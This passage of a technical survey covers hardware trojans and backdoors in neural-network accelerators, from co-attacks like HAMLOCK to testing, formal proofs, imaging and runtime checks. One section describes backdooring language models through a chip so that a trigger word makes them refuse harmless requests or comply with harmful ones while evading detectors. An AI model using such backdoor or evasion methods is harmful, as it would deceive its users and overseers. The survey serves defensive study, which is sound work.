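The special-image triggers were clumsy because a small circuit had to recognise the picture. An attacker who can alter both the network's weights and the chip can make the network recognise the picture instead, so the circuit only has to respond to a simple internal signal.

This division also makes the backdoor harder to find. Suppose the edited weights make one neuron unusually active when a stop sign carries a yellow square, and the chip raises the score for "right of way" whenever that neuron is unusually active. A photograph of a marked stop sign then gives these answers:

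| | Trusted chip | Infected chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | "Stop" | "Stop" |
| Edited weights | "Stop" | "Right of way" |

The error occurs only when the infected chip runs the edited weights on an input containing the trigger. Screening the edited weights on a trusted chip therefore gives the right answer, even with the yellow square in the picture. Tests of the chip also reveal no error, because they use factory patterns or another network, in which that neuron has no special role.

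### A network hidden inside a network

Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) described an early attack of this kind in *Hu-Fu*. Warnecke and colleagues credit them, along with Clements and Lao, with first proposing hardware trojans against neural networks. In *Hu-Fu*, the attacker supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares networks to run on it, but does not control the input images.

The attacker first trains some of the network's weights to give wrong answers, then freezes them and trains the remaining weights until the network as a whole gives correct answers. Normally the chip adds up the contributions of all the weights. When the trigger signal is on, it sets the later-trained weights' contributions to zero, so only the malicious weights determine the answer. The signal can come from a single pin on the chip, so the input image doesn't have to contain anything unusual.

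Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a hidden part that confused aeroplanes with cars. Its normal accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for the clean network. With the signal on, it swapped the labels of 92.6% of aeroplanes and cars, while accuracy on the other eight classes fell only slightly. The hidden part must match how the accelerator divides up its arithmetic, and a version for a different type of accelerator succeeded only 70.4% of the time. On photographs of 1,283 people from the YouTube Faces collection, the attack swapped two people's identities every time. These experiments were done in software, with only a simple simulation of the circuit.

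To expose this trojan, a tester would have to run ordinary pictures while varying the signals on the chip's pins and other possible triggers, and compare the answers with a trusted chip's. Unusual pictures would not expose it. The tester might also find signs of it by deleting weights from the model. In the more successful version, the hidden part consists of five of the nine weights in each 3-by-3 filter. Deleting the other four without retraining would ruin most networks, so one that could still recognise eight of its ten classes would be suspicious. The tester would have to guess which weights to delete, but knowing the accelerator's layout would narrow the choice.

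### Thirty weights replaced inside the chip

In an attack that Warnecke and colleagues presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024, the chip itself substitutes the malicious weights. The delivered model is unchanged, so a scanner that examines it will find no backdoor.

They tested the trojan on a Xilinx accelerator running VGG-16, trained on German road signs. The trigger was a square covering 6.25% of the image. With 30 weights replaced, the attack succeeded on 78.15% of stop signs bearing the trigger. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, roughly matching the clean network on this chip. Storing the clean network's weights in 8 bits had already reduced its accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, so a customer who noticed a three-point drop could attribute it to the 8-bit storage.

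The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that is their share of the final layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. The whole network has well over ten million, so their share of the model is far smaller. A smaller trigger makes the sticker less conspicuous but requires more replacements, and the chip has to store them, so the trojan must be larger. In software tests, a 90% success rate took seven replacements with the 6.25% square, 80 with a 2.25% square and 617 with a 1% square.

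The attacker must control the circuit and later gain access to a device, but doesn't need the training data. Warnecke and colleagues used 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city.

Warnecke and colleagues suggest testing the chip by comparing many of its outputs with those of the same 8-bit model in software. A comparison at delivery would find nothing, because the trojan does nothing until the attacker loads the false weights, so the owner would have to repeat the test later. Once the weights are loaded, the chip uses them for every picture, with or without the trigger square. Most of the changed weights feed the score for the attacker's chosen class, so that score should often be slightly wrong on ordinary pictures even when the final answer is right. A tester who compares exact scores instead of labels might therefore find the trojan without knowing the trigger. Warnecke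 and colleagues report no such experiment, and rounding could hide some of the differences.

The owner could also change the order in which the model's parameters reach the chip. The trojan would then no longer make its replacements in the right place, but this would not reveal the trojan to the owner.

### A few neurons that signal the trigger

*HAMLOCK*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, divides the work as in the yellow-square example. The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel square, and either one neuron or three neurons in different layers signal its presence to the chip.

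The paper tests the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a dataset of German road sign images. The ranges in the next table cover different networks and versions of the attack.

| Images | Loss of normal accuracy, in points | Success with one neuron | Success with three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 to 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.1 to 1.0 | 100% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 100% | 94% to 96% |
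| ImageNet | 0.8 to 2.8 | 100% | 93% to 97% |

The paper's text reports 100% success throughout, but its results show this only for the one-neuron versions and for MNIST. Without the infected chip, the edited models gave the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.6% of marked images.

The attacker must control both the weights and the chip, and needs about 100 sample images. A dishonest manufacturer can edit the network that a customer sends in. Alternatively, the attacker can publish an edited model and wait for a customer to take it to that manufacturer.

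Two well-known model scanners failed to flag any of the edited models:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small added pattern can make the model choose.
- MNTD looks for statistical traces of a backdoor, using a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models.

These failures are weak evidence that dividing the backdoor hid it from the scanners, because both also missed DFBA, a conventional backdoor entirely in the weights. A better comparison comes from two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, which examine how the model processes each image and try to pick out those that carry a trigger. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.89 and 1.0 against DFBA but between 0.47 and 0.51 against *HAMLOCK*. Such detectors have little to find when the model still classifies an image with the trigger correctly.

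The paper argues that logic tests and power measurements would miss the trojan, but it does not report trying either, and nobody has shown that the chip would pass inspection. In the smallest accelerator, the three-neuron trojan increased the area by only 0.1% but the power consumption by 3.4%.

The combined test that would work depends on where the model came from. Customers who trained the network themselves can compare the chip's answers with the original's. If the edit lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, at least 28 answers in every 1,000 would differ, and the tester could find them without the trigger. At 0.8 points, the minimum is eight, and the manufacturer could blame those differences on rounding.

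A customer who downloaded an edited model has no clean original, and the chip's outputs match the edited model's on ordinary images. The tester could use the model to generate images that activate individual neurons as strongly as possible, then run them on both the chip and a trusted machine. According to the paper, a determined defender might find a single altered neuron in the first layer, but three neurons in randomly chosen layers would be much harder to find. However, all three respond to the same square, so an image that strongly activates one may activate the others too. Nobody appears to have tried this test.

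### The same division in language models

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, published in November 2026 by some of the same researchers, adapts the attack to chatbots. Raising one score is enough to change an image's label, but not to produce a fluent reply. In this version, the chip detects the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of internal values. It then overwrites a few other values, once, with a combination that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. This combination causes the edited weights to steer the model towards the kind of reply the attacker wants.

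The trigger can be a word that the model generates, so screening users' prompts would not prevent the attack. For example, a request to recommend an AI assistant may contain no trigger, but the attack can begin when the model mentions OpenAI in its answer.

A triggered Qwen2.5-3B refused 99.9% of harmless requests with the infected chip active and 3.3% without it. For a triggered Llama-2-7B, the rates were 99.7% and 9.4%. Attacks meant to make the models comply with harmful requests succeeded about 82% of the time with the chip and at most 3.1% without it. A recent scanner designed to recover hidden triggers from a model's weights found none.

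The trojan is easier to expose than the random tests described earlier suggest. In a test, the trigger fired on 1.9% of ordinary prompts with Qwen and 3.5% with Llama. At Qwen's rate, about 160 such prompts would have a 95% chance of firing it at least once.

A tester could also see the effect by comparing the chip with trusted hardware. In the refusal attack on Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 1.2% to 7.0% when the infected chip was active. A test of 500 such prompts would produce about 35 refusals instead of six. The attack that makes models comply with harmful requests would be harder to notice this way, because it hardly changed their behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

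BEAT, a detector that needs only the replies, caught 93% to 97% of triggered harmful requests when the payload took effect immediately, but 5% to 12% when the payload was delayed by 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A tester would therefore have to examine whole replies, although giving BEAT a longer window improved detection only slightly.

The hardware evidence is limited. The researchers added the trojan to an FPGA design for a model with 260,000 parameters, where it took four extra lookup tables, but the models in their main experiments have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They recommend that defenders verify the model and the chip together, but leave developing a method to others.

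### A wrong key instead of an added circuit

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, found a way for a foundry to create a backdoor without adding any circuitry. Logic locking is a defense against dishonest foundries. The designer builds a lock into the circuit, which then works correctly only with a secret key that the foundry never receives. With a wrong key, the locked part makes errors on a small set of values, and the set depends on the key.

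The foundry makes extra chips and searches for a wrong key that produces errors when the network processes images of one class. It then loads that key and sells the chips on the gray market. An inspector who compared such a chip's circuit with the original design would find no difference, since only the key is wrong. The attack relies on the network's existing tendency to produce certain internal values for certain classes, so the foundry does not have to edit the model.

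In a simulation on CIFAR-10, two wrong keys each targeted one class in the largest network. Accuracy on the target class fell by 74 points on average, while accuracy on the others fell by 1.7. Keys were less selective in a small digit-recognition network, where one key cut accuracy by 37 points on the 1s but also by 22 points on the 9s.

The attacker must control manufacturing and own a correctly unlocked chip to learn from. Even then, the attacker can choose which class the network misclassifies but has little influence over which wrong label it gives. When Xu and colleagues tried to steer the errors towards a chosen label, that label's share of the answers rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average.

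A combined test would easily expose this backdoor, because its trigger is an entire class of ordinary images. If the ten classes are equally common, overall accuracy falls by about nine points, and checking each class separately would show which one was failing. Running the same model on a correctly unlocked chip would show that the fault was not in the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger isn't very stealthy and suggest looking for keys that affect only a few images within a class. They did not demonstrate such a key, which would be much harder to detect by testing.

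### Backdoors that depend on an untampered chip

A model can also behave differently on two chips when neither chip has been tampered with. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 30 November 2026) reported a demonstration by the security company CertiK, whose researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into copies of an Alibaba Qwen model with identical weights. The copy on a server with an Nvidia A100 returned a polite greeting, while the copy on a MacBook issued a command that opened the Calculator app.

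The difference came from how the two systems handle extremely small numbers. Doubling 2⁻¹³⁰ gave 2⁻¹²⁹ on the server and zero on the Mac. CertiK trained the model so that such a value controlled part of its behaviour. The value kept a neuron active on the server but became zero on the Mac.

Weight2Shell is therefore a backdoor in the model, not a hardware trojan. The attacker needs only to control the weights and know what kinds of machine the victim uses. Inspecting either chip would reveal nothing, because both work as their makers intended. The relevant test is to run the model on every type of hardware and software it will use, but the tester still needs an input that makes the difference visible.

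Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) had already studied a similar attack on image classifiers in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which differs between GPUs. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely change a network's answer, so the attacker edits the model until its two highest scores for a chosen image are almost equal, then tries many slightly altered versions of the model until two GPUs give different answers. Success rates were 94% or higher for nearly every pair of GPUs, and the edited models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. However, each backdoor affects only particular images, and success fell below 50% when the attacker tried to target more than four.

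These backdoors complicate the earlier rule that a correct answer from a trusted chip points to a trojan or an induced fault. If the trusted chip is of a different type, the cause may instead be a model backdoor that exploits rounding. Testing a second chip of the suspect type would not distinguish these causes, because a trojan in the shared design would affect both chips. Software that exactly reproduces the chip's intended arithmetic would be a better reference, since it would reproduce errors caused by rounding but not those caused by a trojan.

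Retraining can also help show whether rounding or a trojan caused an error. After a single training step on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors built by Möller and colleagues still worked, whereas the attack in *HAMLOCK* still succeeded at least 90% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. If an error disappears after one small update, rounding is therefore the more likely cause, although an update could also disable a trojan that activates only with one exact set of weights.

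## Finding a trojan before the chip is used

Comparing a chip's answers with a trusted reference usually exposes a trojan only if one of the test inputs fires the trigger. To find the trojan before anyone uses the chip, a defender can either choose inputs that are more likely to fire the trigger or examine the circuit itself, which does not require the trigger to fire.

### Driving rare signals on purpose

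Attackers build many triggers from signals that seldom take a particular value. Chakraborty and colleagues designed MERO to generate tests that deliberately produce those rare values. It runs random inputs through the clean design, lists the rare signals, and then flips bits in the inputs until the tests have driven every listed signal to its rare value at least N times. They used N = 1,000.

Suppose a trigger needs four independent signals, each of which takes its rare value in 10% of random tests. One random test fires it with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now take 1,000 tests that all set the first signal to its rare value. The other three still have to match by chance, so

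expected firings: 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1

chance of at least one firing: 1 − (1 − 0.1³)^1,000 ≈ 63%

The tests chosen for the other three signals improve these odds. But if the trigger needs eight such signals, the expected number of firings is only 1,000 × 0.1⁷, or 0.0001. MERO therefore does badly against complex triggers, and *AdaTest* adds that driving every rare signal N times can be impractical. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which MERO fired only 0.2% of the triggers in a small processor called MIPS.

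TARMAC, a method by Lyu and Mishra, activates many rare signals in a single test. It first uses a solver, software that finds inputs meeting a logical condition or shows that none exist, to check which pairs of rare signals can occur together. It then looks for large groups in which every pair is compatible, and uses the solver to search for one input that activates the whole group. This last step is necessary because compatible pairs don't guarantee a compatible group. For example, with three bits x, y and z, any two of the conditions "x differs from y", "y differs from z" and "x differs from z" can hold at once, but never all three.

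DETERRENT searches for such groups with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program earns a larger reward for a larger group. In the MIPS processor it found a group of 53 signals, and one test that activates all 53 fires all 292,825 four-signal triggers an attacker could build from them.

Gohil and colleagues planted 100 random four-signal triggers in each of eight circuits and counted how many each method fired. The table shows the results for four of the circuits.

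| Circuit | Gates | Random inputs | Factory test patterns | TARMAC | DETERRENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6288, a multiplier | 2,416 | 54% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | 10% | 4% | 73% | 85% |
| s15850 | 2,412 | 3% | 3% | 79% | 81% |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

The two directed methods fire far more triggers than random or factory tests, and they differ little from each other in how many they fire. DETERRENT's main advantage is that it needs fewer tests, such as 1,304 instead of 25,000 on the processor. Gohil and colleagues report an average 169-fold reduction across the other seven circuits, but two circuits account for most of that average. On four of the seven, the reduction was less than twofold.

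These rates are hard to extend to an accelerator. If each of the 256 processing elements in the earlier example contained only a multiplier like c6288, the array would have over 600,000 gates, about 26 times as many as the largest circuit in the experiment. The planted triggers also used only signals that the software had listed as rare, so the rates don't apply to triggers built from common signals, such as the one in the language-model trojan.

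Testing can also miss sequence triggers. Gohil and colleagues assume that testers can use scan access, a test mode that loads chosen values directly into a chip's memory elements, so that they don't have to find a photograph that produces those values in a deep layer. But a foundry that adds a counter to the chip need not connect it to the scan circuitry, and then the tester can't set it.

### Leaving fewer rare signals to use

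A designer can also make rare combinations harder to build. Consider a circuit with three random input bits, A, B and C:

original: (A and C) or (A and not B and not C) or (A and B and C)

simplified: (A and not B) or (A and C)

Both versions give the same output for all eight inputs. The second and third terms are each true for one input in eight in the original circuit and one in four in the simplified one. Suppose a trigger needs one such term to be true in each of four separate copies of the circuit. It fires on one random input in 8⁴, or 4,096, in the original and one in 4⁴, or 256, after the simplification, so random tests would reach it 16 times as often in the simplified version.

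Jayasena and Mishra instructed the design software to minimise the circuit area of five larger designs. The number of signals below the 10% threshold fell by between 3.4% and 11.8%. MERO then generated its tests 6% to 14% faster, and TARMAC 18% to 28% faster. Both also fired more of the planted triggers in the one design where Jayasena and Mishra checked this.

The benefit is modest because an attacker needs only a handful of rare signals, and most rare signals remain. Even the largest reduction, 11.8%, removes only about 40% of the possible four-signal combinations. An attacker can also create new rare signals by combining common ones. Another of the paper's suggestions, sharing one arithmetic unit between tasks instead of building two, suits accelerators poorly because their speed comes from many units working in parallel.

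### Looking for circuitry that does nothing

The remaining methods don't have to fire the trigger. Hicks and colleagues proposed unused-circuit identification, which looks for parts of a design that never affect its outputs during ordinary tests. An engineer then has to decide whether each part is malicious or just rarely needed.

*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes two later tools that work on similar principles. VeriTrust looks for a trigger among the circuit states that the tests did not cover. FANCI estimates how likely each wire is to influence an output and flags the wires with the least influence. For example, if a circuit checks whether eight bits match a secret pattern, each bit affects the result only when the other seven match, which happens one time in 128 with random data.

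Neither tool needs a trusted design, but both can miss complex sequential triggers. If the trigger checks a few bits at a time and stores its progress, no single bit has such a small influence. Unused-circuit identification has a similar weakness, as Sturton and colleagues showed with the malicious circuits mentioned earlier.

A more recent approach looks for the typical structure of a trojan instead of low activity. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) argues that trojans written into RTL leave stable patterns after software converts the code into gates. The method searches for these patterns by grouping related wires into words and tracing how signals flow between the words. It also needs no trusted chip. It could help a company that receives an IP block as gates without the original code, but an attacker who knows which structures it looks for could try to avoid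 them.

### Proving that data takes its proper path

Formal verification considers every possible input without running them one by one. Chen and colleagues used it on their sequence-triggered trojans, which a week of random simulation had failed to activate. With JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, they checked two rules about the digit reader:

- Data that reaches the convolution module must have come through the on-chip memory.
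- Weights and constants that leave the memory must go through the convolution module before they reach the circuit's outputs.

For each rule, JasperGold searched for a path that broke it. The trojans that replaced pixels or weights broke the first rule, because they connected the convolution module to another source. The trojan that leaked the weights broke the second by sending them straight to the output wires. JasperGold found every trojan and displayed the illegal path, so an engineer could see where the trojan had altered the circuit. The checks took 0.3 seconds on average.

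The result shows an advantage of formal verification. The path exists in the circuit whether or not the trigger fires, so neither a rare sequence nor a long delay can hide it. But there are three reasons not to expect the same success on a commercial accelerator.

The digit reader is a very small circuit. Larger designs contain more possible paths, and many of them are legitimate exceptions, such as test circuitry or a shortcut that passes one layer's results directly to the next. The 0.3 seconds also doesn't include the time engineers spend writing the rules, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand.

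More importantly, they already knew the attacks when they wrote the rules. All their trojans sent data along a forbidden path, and both rules check for forbidden paths. In a fairer test, one team would write the rules for a clean design and another would insert the trojans without seeing the rules.

A payload can also corrupt data without changing its route. Suppose a trojan inside a processing element adds 1,000 to a sum when a rare value arrives. The pixels and weights still come from the memory, and the result still leaves through the convolution module, so both rules hold. The memory-controller trojan that writes zeros also breaks neither rule, because feature maps are supposed to pass through that controller.

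To catch such payloads, an engineer would need to prove that each sum is correct for all possible inputs. A computer can check every input pair of a single 8-bit multiplier, but the sum for one 3-by-3 colour filter has 27 pixels and 27 weights of 8 bits each, or about 10¹³⁰ combinations. Formal tools don't try combinations one at a time, but long sums of products are still difficult for them. Chen and colleagues wrote rules that compare each module's calculations with its specification, but the detections they present come from the path rules.

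### Comparing a design with itself

Duque Antón and colleagues developed a proof that requires neither a trusted design nor a specification of what the circuit should compute. It relies on a property of many accelerators, which they call non-interference: the result for one input does not depend on earlier inputs. If F(s, x) is the circuit's behaviour when it starts in state s and receives input x, a clean accelerator should satisfy

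F(s₁, x) = F(s₂, x) for every input x and every pair of starting states s₁ and s₂

The software gives two copies of the same design identical inputs but lets their memories start with different contents. If the design contains a sequential trojan, the solver can choose a state in which the trojan is active in one copy and dormant in the other. The copies then behave differently in a way that points to the payload. For the eight-digit combination lock described earlier, the solver doesn't have to find the digits, because it can start one copy with all eight already matched. A month-long delay doesn't help the attacker either, because the solver can start one copy with the delay already over.

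The software keeps each proof small by following the input through the circuit one clock cycle at a time. It first proves that every signal the input can reach in one cycle is the same in both copies, then uses that result to check the signals reachable in the next cycle. Finally, it lists any memory elements or outputs that no input can reach, because they might contain a trojan driven only by a timer.

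The method found all 28 sequential trojans in a public collection of infected encryption circuits. Failed proofs exposed 27 of them, and the final list exposed the other. Each proof took one to three seconds. The clean AES circuits produced no false alarms, and the RSA circuits produced two, which an engineer could resolve.

A neural-network accelerator would be harder to check because it stores weights and builds up sums over many cycles. If the two copies start with different weights or half-finished sums, their outputs will differ even without a trojan. Engineers can tell the solver to assume that those values are equal, but if they mistakenly include one of the trojan's memory elements in that assumption, the solver may miss the trojan. A chip that runs language models also keeps values from earlier words, so those values would have to count as part of the input.

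Comparing two copies of a design does not detect combinational triggers, which have no memory, even when the design suits the method. Both copies contain the same trojan and receive the same input, so the trigger fires in both or in neither. A trigger that checks whether one feature-map value lies in a rare range could therefore go undetected. Duque Antón and colleagues exclude such trojans, including three in the same collection, and consider other methods effective against them.

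Some older formal methods can miss trojans. Bounded model checking examines only a fixed number of clock cycles from the start, so it can find a trigger that fires within those cycles but miss one that fires later. Methods that track secret data can prove that a key never reaches an output, but that proof doesn't rule out a payload that changes an image's label.

### Letting AI read the code

Language models can read RTL much as they read ordinary software. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) prompted general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, to identify suspicious lines. It notes that removing a trojan becomes far more expensive at later design stages, which is a good reason to review the RTL before it is turned into gates.

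In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a more specialised detector. They used GPT-4.1 to insert trojans into about 4,000 clean designs, which produced over 17,000 infected ones. Before training, they removed comments and names that would have revealed the trojans. A language model trained on circuit code converts each design into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the list to decide whether the design contains a trojan.

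The best versions had an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans found, and a perfect detector scores 1. GPT-4o, prompted without special training, scored 0.96. When the detector ranked lines by how suspicious they were, the malicious ones consistently appeared in the top 3% to 5%.

False alarms matter more in practice than the score suggests. About 80% of the test designs were infected (roughly 3,530, compared with 880 clean ones), whereas nearly all the blocks a company buys should be clean. If 99% of alarms were correct and the detector found 99% of trojans, it raised about 35 false alarms, or one for every 25 clean designs. At that rate, a chip with 1,000 clean blocks and one infected block would produce about 40 false alarms alongside the real one. Engineers could still review 41 blocks by hand, so the detector would be useful for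 deciding where to look first.

A trojan written by a skilled attacker might be much harder to find. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise patterns typical of that model's code. Each clean design also had four infected versions. Unless Xiao and colleagues kept all versions of a design in the same set, the classifier could have scored better because it had seen nearly the same code during training.

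Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, connected a chat assistant to programs for simulation and formal verification. They demonstrated it on a small encryption block in which they had planted a trojan. The trojan leaked the secret key through a status light after the block received three particular bytes in sequence. Three random bytes would match that sequence about six times in 100 million tries.

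When a user asked the assistant to check the design, it found seven memory elements that the block did not need. It then wrote a simulation that included the trigger sequence from the code, and the key leaked as expected. An AI reviewer that has identified the trigger has an advantage over random testing because it can activate the trigger on the first attempt.

The trojan in this demonstration was easy to find, however. Its seven extra memory elements had names such as "trojan_armed", and they would be much less obvious in an accelerator with many thousands of elements. The formal check is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It failed at the first step, before three bytes could have arrived, so the solver probably started with values that the circuit would not have after a normal reset. The simulation is better evidence that the sequence causes the leak.

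*VeriChat* also reports a "faithfulness" score of 87.73%, the share of factual claims that were correct when the assistant answered 40 questions about hardware security. This score doesn't measure trojan detection. The paper tests detection on only one example, so it gives no detection rate.

Attackers can run the same AI models on their own trojans and revise the code until the models stop flagging it. An outside company hired to train a detector could also add a backdoor that makes it approve circuits with a chosen feature, as Pan and Mishra showed in *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*.

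### Measuring power and delay

Once the chip has been made, testers can look for the physical effects of extra circuitry. A trigger consumes power while it checks passing data, even if it never fires, and its added gates can slow the signals they connect to. *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan* (2017) explains that such methods compare the chip's measurements with those of a trojan-free circuit, often called a golden chip.

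Trojans are hard to find mainly because no two clean chips of the same design are identical. Suppose their power consumption varies by 5%, and power is proportional to area. The memory-controller trojan that writes zeros takes up 0.00024% of the accelerator, so its effect would be about 20,000 times smaller than the normal variation. Even if testers could measure the controller separately, the trojan takes up only 0.09% of it, so its effect would still be about 55 times smaller than the variation.

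Tests that make rare signals switch more often can strengthen a trojan's effect on power use. *MERS* applies the idea behind MERO to power measurement, choosing inputs that increase activity in a possible trojan relative to the rest of the circuit. This is easier than fully activating the trigger, because partial activation can be enough to reveal the trojan. The effect must still be large enough to distinguish from normal variation between chips.

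Power measurement might work better against larger trojans in small devices. The three-neuron trojan in *HAMLOCK* raised the smallest accelerator's power consumption by 3.4%, which testers could plausibly detect if they had a clean chip for comparison. But if the trojan was already in the RTL, every chip the foundry makes will contain it, so testers will have no clean chip to compare against.

### Comparing images of the silicon with the layout

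The most direct way to check a foundry's work is to photograph the circuit. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips. One team made ten small changes per chip, and another tried to find them by comparing electron-microscope images with the design files.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the first team altered the files because the chips already existed. For example, replacing a working cell in the file with an empty filler cell made the chip appear to contain an added cell. The second team ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose its lowest layer, then took thousands of images. Software aligned the images with the file and compared each cell with others of the same type.

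| Manufacturing process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where different cells look more alike and the images were noisier. Six replacements are too few to estimate a detection rate, since three out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 88%. But the attacker studied by Dorschel and colleagues also replaces one cell with another, and the most advanced accelerators have features much smaller than 28 nanometres. Better microscopes and a clean room would probably help, because dust and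 debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

The imaged areas were also small, between about 1 and 2 mm². At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about 17 months to cover the 331 mm² accelerator that Hu and colleagues used for comparison. The software would raise around 120,000 false alarms. Imaging the memory controller alone, which covers about 0.9 mm², would take roughly a day and a half. Imaging is therefore much more practical when an inspector already suspects a particular block.

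Because the process destroys the chip, a buyer can only inspect a sample. If the foundry altered 1% of the chips, a sample of ten would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one. If testers measure each sampled chip's power consumption before opening it, the measurements from chips that pass can serve as the clean reference for the unopened chips.

Designers can also try to prevent a foundry from adding a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to remove weaknesses from layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts retained some weaknesses an attacker could exploit, so a chip with a careful layout still needs to be inspected.

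### Which supplier each method can check

Most of these methods can find trojans from only some of the suppliers. The next table shows where each one is most useful.

| Method | What the defender examines | Trusted design or chip needed? | Whose trojan it is best suited to finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that drive rare signals | Finished chip | Yes, a clean gate-level design | Foundry |
| Search for unused circuitry | RTL or gates | No | IP supplier or integrator |
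| Proof about data paths | RTL | No, but engineers must know the proper paths | IP supplier or integrator |
| Proof with two copies | RTL | No | IP supplier or integrator, if the trigger is sequential |
| AI review | RTL | No | IP supplier or integrator |
| Power and timing measurement | Finished chip | Yes, usually a clean chip | Foundry |
| Imaging | Finished chip | Yes, a clean layout | Foundry |

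A trojan added by design software falls between the two groups, because it appears after engineers have reviewed the RTL but before the foundry receives the layout. Engineers can look for it with equivalence checking, which can prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically. They compare the gates with the reviewed RTL, preferably using software from a different vendor, and then need a similar check between the gates and the layout.

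Each check uses the design approved by the previous one as its trusted reference, so the RTL review is especially important. If that review misses a trojan inserted by an IP supplier, the equivalence check will pass because the RTL and the gates both contain the trojan, and the microscope images will match the layout because it contains the trojan too.

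## Catching a trojan by comparing results during use

A trojan that passed every check before delivery can still be caught when it fires, because its result will usually differ from that of a trusted system repeating the same computation. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the attacker supplies it. Suppose a camera films a stop sign next to a poster that the attacker put up as the trigger. The infected accelerator classifies the sign as "right of way", the trusted system classifies it as "stop", and the car can respond to the mismatch by slowing down or alerting the driver.

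The comparison has to continue for as long as the chip is in use. FINN's single-input check missed trojans that did not activate until the fifth image, and Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a larger number. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* gives the example of a self-driving car whose trojan stays dormant until the car has covered a certain distance, so that the failure looks like wear. In the same article, Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, calls checks on a model's internal behaviour during operation potentially "very effective", but *HAMLOCK* does not develop such a defense.

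### Comparing the chip with software

In *2L-3W*, Odetola, Groves and Hasan (2019) ran two small networks on an FPGA board and compared each layer's output with the outputs of the original software and of a simulation of the hardware design. For each pair of values, they divided the smaller magnitude by the larger, then averaged these ratios over the layer. An average of 1 means all the magnitudes match.

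With 32-bit numbers, the layers of LeNet scored between 0.97 and almost 1. When the researchers stored the weights in 8 bits and the intermediate values in 24, the scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.84, although the network's answers stayed the same on all 100 test images. Nobody had planted a trojan, so a defender who compares a chip with ordinary software has to tolerate large differences and could miss a payload's effects among them.

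The score is also too insensitive for security work. One wrong value among the 3,456 in LeNet's first layer lowers the average by at most 0.0003. Because the score ignores signs, a payload that turned 5 into −5 would not change it. The score was a tool for finding design errors, but a search for trojans should compare the values one by one.

Most of the tolerance is avoidable. In the paper's sample values, the board and the design simulation agree exactly, even with fewer bits, so the number format caused the differences from the original software. A reference model that copies the chip's format and rounding needs no tolerance, so a single wrong bit counts as a mismatch. But the design simulation can't serve as that reference if the attacker wrote the design, so somebody else has to write the model from the specification.

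Odetola, Adeyemo and colleagues (2023), in *FM-ModComp*, change the feature maps and compare the hardware's results with those of software. Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, describe the method as a way to make triggers more likely to fire during testing. Suppose a trigger fires on values more than three standard deviations from a mean of zero. If the tester multiplies every value in the feature map by 1.5, values that were more than two standard deviations away will now set it off. Under a bell curve, this raises the share of values that can do so from 0.27% to 4.6%. The altered feature map may no longer correspond to any real picture, but the tester can still check whether the results agree if the software receives the same altered values. Scaling would help much less against a trigger that needs a particular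 sequence of labels.

Comparing results also helps detect slow damage. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* presents six trojans that gradually corrupt a network's parameters, in one case until accuracy on an FPGA had fallen to 15.2%. An operator who compared each week's accuracy with the previous week's might overlook the decline. A reference model with its own copy of the weights doesn't drift, so comparing the accelerator's scores with the reference model's would reveal the first change.

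### Using another supplier's chip

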